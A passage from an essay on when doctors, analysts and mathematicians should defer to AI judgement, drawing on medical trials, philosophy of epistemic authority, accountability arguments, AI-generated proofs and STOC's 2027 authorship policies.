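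People can still improve the result when the AI is the better reasoner. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answering questions alone got just over a third right, and an AI picked at random from their team got just over half. Together they got 81.7 per cent. The people rarely supplied their own answer, as only 7.7 per cent of final answers differed from both AI answers on offer. They seem to have been much better at choosing between answers than at producing them. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with AI did about as well as the AI alone, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference either way.

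"AI alone" also overstates how independently the AI worked in these medical trials. Someone had already examined the patient, chosen which findings to record and written them up as a case with a question at the end. The trials are good evidence that an AI can weigh written evidence better than many doctors, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI or a doctor would be more likely to notice something left out of the case, such as a drip the nurses had started.

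### The philosophical case for deferring

Philosophers argued for deferring to experts before AI was good enough to defer to. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Each had to take much of the paper on trust, so if everyone had to check the evidence personally, we would know very little. Hardwig concluded that depending on experts is rational, and that it can be irrational to insist on thinking for oneself.

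Linda Zagzebski went further in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Suppose I have good grounds to think I'm more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself. In her view, the authority's belief should then *replace* my own reasons on the question, not just be added to them. If I weigh it with my other reasons, I will sometimes overrule it, and since I'm less reliable than the authority, I will usually be wrong when I do.

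In the earlier example, the doctor is right in 70 per cent of cases and the AI in 95 per cent. When they disagree and one of them is right, it is the AI about eight times in nine. To overrule it sensibly, the doctor needs a sign that is more than eight times as common in disagreements where she is right as in those where the AI is right. Her own confidence is unlikely to be that good a sign, but knowing that the AI was not given the drug chart might be.

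Hauswald (2025) argues that AI systems can function as authorities of this kind. If so, the doctor should treat the model's answer much as her patient treats her answers.

Critics of replacement think an authority's view should count as strong evidence alongside one's own reasons rather than replace them. If a model recommends that a patient with low sodium drink several litres of plain water, which could kill him, a doctor who has set her own reasons aside has no basis for objecting. A defender can reply that such advice shows the model is not an authority on this question, but the doctor needs her own knowledge to recognize that. Replacement is therefore safe only for people who keep their own knowledge of the subject, even though it tells them not to use that knowledge.

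*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that high accuracy doesn't give an AI genuine expertise or oblige people to rely on its predictions. That may be right about what "expertise" means. But a doctor who disagrees with an AI still has to decide which answer is more likely to help her patient, and that likelihood doesn't depend on whether the AI counts as an expert.

### What accuracy leaves out

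A common reply is that only a person can answer for the decision. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues against Hauswald that language models can't be epistemic authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who outsource work to AI remain fully responsible for mistakes, though they may sometimes share responsibility with the designers.

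Accountability is a reason to have a person responsible for the outcome, but not a reason to overrule the AI. Doctors trust a thermometer over a hand on the forehead, even though a thermometer can't be held accountable. If anything, a doctor who must answer for the outcome has more reason to follow the better reasoner. To be accountable, she must be able to explain why relying on the AI was sensible and to step in when it no longer is.

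The patient's goals give her a better reason to stay involved. Suppose the diuretic keeps his lungs clear, and he cares most about being well enough for his daughter's wedding on Saturday. Stopping the drug may be best for his sodium but leave him too breathless to go. The specialists who set the standard for Wu and colleagues rated medical harm, so a model could score perfectly without considering the wedding. The doctor can tell the AI about it, and a good model might prompt her for it. But she and the patient have to decide how much the wedding matters, because being more accurate about sodium doesn't give an AI the right to decide that.

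Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes happen together. A doctor who never suspects a drip harms her own patients, and a colleague may eventually notice. But if a widely used model never suspects one, every hospital that follows it makes the same mistake, and there may be nobody left to disagree. A less accurate person can still be valuable because she makes different mistakes, provided she forms her view before reading the AI's.

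The independent view can also come from another AI model. Wu and colleagues had AI models review each other's plans. Scores were about 2.6 percentage points higher when a model reviewed another model's work than when it reviewed its own, and teams of models from different companies did better than a single company's models checking themselves. The researchers suggest that models from different companies make partly different mistakes. Correlated errors are therefore a good reason to get a second opinion, but only sometimes a reason to get it from a person.

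Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that people gain knowledge only when they grasp why a belief is true, not when they merely have a reliable source for it. People who settle for reliably correct answers are less able to justify their beliefs. If enough of them do this, a whole profession may lose the ability to judge its sources.

Hardwig could answer that most of what anyone believes is already second-hand. But in his physics example, someone understood each part of the work. If an AI does the reasoning and everyone accepts the result, perhaps nobody understands it. How much this matters depends on what people want from the inquiry. A patient who wants his sodium to rise loses little if nobody can explain why the treatment worked, but a hospital that has to treat the next unusual case loses more.

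### Judging the process and handling the AI

Ferrario and colleagues ask when people who depend on a doctor, such as the patient or a regulator, rather than the doctor herself, should accept what she and an AI conclude together. They answer with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually gives good results. On this view, a record of the pair beating both the person and the AI is evidence of a reliable process, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. If an AI never made a mistake on some task, no pair could beat it, yet a doctor who always deferred to it would be part of a very reliable process.

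The patient can look for three kinds of evidence. The first is performance, including whether people catch errors and whether results hold up for different groups. The second is whether the procedure meets the field's standards, for example by addressing the right question and being tested under real conditions. The third is whether the hospital trains its staff, monitors results and controls updates.

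The paper also puts a price on involving a person. If Δ is the pair's improvement over the better of the two alone, *c* the cost of working together and λ the smallest improvement per unit of cost that an institution will accept, then the pairing is worthwhile when

Δ − λ*c* > 0.

Suppose having a doctor review a thousand cases would take 50 hours and prevent two more errors than the AI alone. A hospital that wants at least one error prevented for every ten hours (λ = 0.1) would need the review to prevent five. The result is 2 − 5 = −3, so the hospital should spend those hours elsewhere. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic examiner who uses software to compare voices on robbery calls. She and the software nearly always agree, and every extra round of checking delays trials, so the laboratory does better to rely on tested limits, peer review and control over software versions.

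On this account, the patient could be justified in trusting a doctor who only defers. But someone still has to decide whether the question is the right one, set the limits and test each update. Whoever does this leads the process as a whole, even if nobody leads the reasoning about this patient.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that a person who works with an AI she can't fully understand or predict should see herself as its *handler*, like a soldier who works with a combat dog. The handler of a dog that searches for explosives, for example, can't smell the explosive and would be foolish to overrule the dog. But he decides where to search, notices when the dog is behaving oddly, and is responsible for the result.

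Wood argues that a handler's trust comes more from familiarity than from seeing how the system works inside. He therefore wants handlers to be present while engineers train the system, to try to trick or break it themselves, and to take part in repairs. He also lists ways the comparison with dogs fails. A dog may make a mistake out of fear, while an AI may make one because of bad data or tampering, and the same fault can spread across many machines at once.

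The proposal is about military systems, isn't backed by a trial, and fits a hospital less well. The doctor wasn't there when a company trained her model, and the company may replace it just as she is learning how it behaves. Unlike a dog, the model can also generate a fluent defense of an answer when she senses that something is wrong with it. Making her responsible for a system she can't predict risks recreating the responsibility/authority double-bind that David Woods described in 1985. Handling works only if the hospital gives her time to test each version on old cases before she relies on it.

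### Mathematics and computer science as a test case

AI now proves theorems that the best human experts had tried and failed to prove, so mathematics and theoretical computer science are a good place to see which parts of the reasoning people keep. One such result concerns the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe what was known before 2026. Karger, Klein and Tarjan had an algorithm that made random choices and took time proportional to *m*, the number of possible links. Without random choices, the best proven bound was Chazelle's, proportional to *m*α(*m*, *n*), where *n* is the number of points and α is a function that grows extremely slowly.

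On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which removes the inverse Ackermann factor α from the running time. AI generated the main ideas, and the researchers verified, simplified and clarified them.

Hardly anyone needed the extra speed, since α stays below five for any network that could exist. In 2002, Pettie and Ramachandran had published an algorithm that was provably as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, among methods that compare costs, but they couldn't say how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works by comparing costs, theirs has always run in linear time. People mostly gained knowledge in November, so an answer that nobody understood would have been worth much less.

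The argument is easier to judge alongside a proof that a computer has checked and no person has read. When a proof is written in a language such as Lean, a program checks every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Some came with Lean certificates, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs.

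| What a person keeps when leading | Khanna, Putterman and Song | A checked proof that nobody has read |
|---|---|---|
| The question | A problem people had worked on for decades | Often an old human problem, if the formal statement matches it |
| The standard of evidence | Proof, as their field defines it | Proof, as people built it into the checker |
| The weighing | They verified the argument | The checker did it |
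| The endorsement | They reworked the argument and put their names to it | People can say only that it passed |
| The power to reopen | They can revisit a step and see what depends on it | People need to study the proof first, or ask an AI |

By this measure the three authors led much of the inquiry even though the ideas were not theirs, because the definition doesn't require people to come up with the options. They also rewrote the proof and took responsibility for it, which referees don't usually do. But part of their work was verifying someone else's argument, and nobody says that referees lead the research they review. It is a close call that depends on how much the authors changed the proof as they simplified it.

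Machine checking removes most of the worry about whether a proof is correct, but people still have to make sure it answers their question and understand how it works. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that Lean may verify a different theorem from the one people intended, so someone has to compare the formal statement with the original question. He also expects people to read the proofs and write clear explanations, which will take time. AI can help with this reading and explaining too. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the proof impossible to read without AI. When she asked a model for two of the proof's central claims, it assembled them from passages throughout the paper.

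The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, require authors to understand what they submit. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Authors who do this couldn't answer basic questions after a talk. The 2027 conference limits each author to five papers and publishes all submissions under their authors' names. The public list has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

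Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides but not give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose substantial use of AI and holds the listed humans responsible for the submission, but none of these rules require the ideas to have come from a person.

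An author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote, so the video has the same weakness as asking the doctor to explain her decision with the page closed. Live questions would reveal more, but with this many papers they would be hard to arrange for every author. STOC calls the policies experiments.

Mathematicians can let AI do the reasoning without losing reliability, because a proof can be checked without knowing or trusting whoever found it. Not every field can do this. Medicine, for example, has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. A urine test can count against one cause of low sodium, but it can't certify the whole diagnosis.

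### When to let the AI's judgement stand

The AI's answer should stand, even when the doctor disagrees with it, if all of these are true:

- Someone has recently tested this version on similar cases, and it did better alone than doctors did with it.
- It has every relevant fact that she has, including what the patient wants.
- Something other than the same AI can catch its mistakes, such as a laboratory test, a model from another company or a regular audit.
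- A wrong answer will come to light in time to limit the harm.
- A person or institution answers for the decision to rely on it.

Under the second condition, when the doctor disagrees with the AI, she should give it any information it lacks and ask again, as she did with the doubled dose of the diuretic. If the answer stays the same once the AI has all her information, her objection is probably one of the eight in nine that are wrong. She should still be able to pause a treatment that looks dangerous while someone else checks, because a short delay usually does less harm than a fatal mistake. No trial has compared this rule with an ordinary right to overrule. The rule also assumes that the model responds to good evidence, and some of the models that Lopez and colleagues tested hardly did.

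Under these conditions she no longer weighs the possible causes herself, and she should say so in her notes. If the patient's family ask why she stopped the drug, she can tell them that the system is right more often than she is in such cases, and that she made sure it had the information about the drip and the dose. That is an honest reason, but it doesn't explain what ruled out the other causes.

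She still leads the rest of the reasoning. She decides what to ask, finds out what the patient wants, and judges whether he resembles the patients the hospital tested the AI on. She also decides what result would make her reopen the case, and looks for it two days later. The hospital decides which kinds of case to hand over to the AI and when to take them back, which it can do only if some of its doctors can still work through those cases themselves.

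The *Salmonella* recall doesn't meet the conditions. Nobody has tested the analyst's AI on enough outbreaks like this one to know how often it is right, and the agency may never learn whether the hummus was the source. The AI's ranking is still evidence, and perhaps better evidence than the analyst's own first impression. But he should keep weighing the hummus against the other possible sources himself, because nobody can yet show him that the AI does it better.
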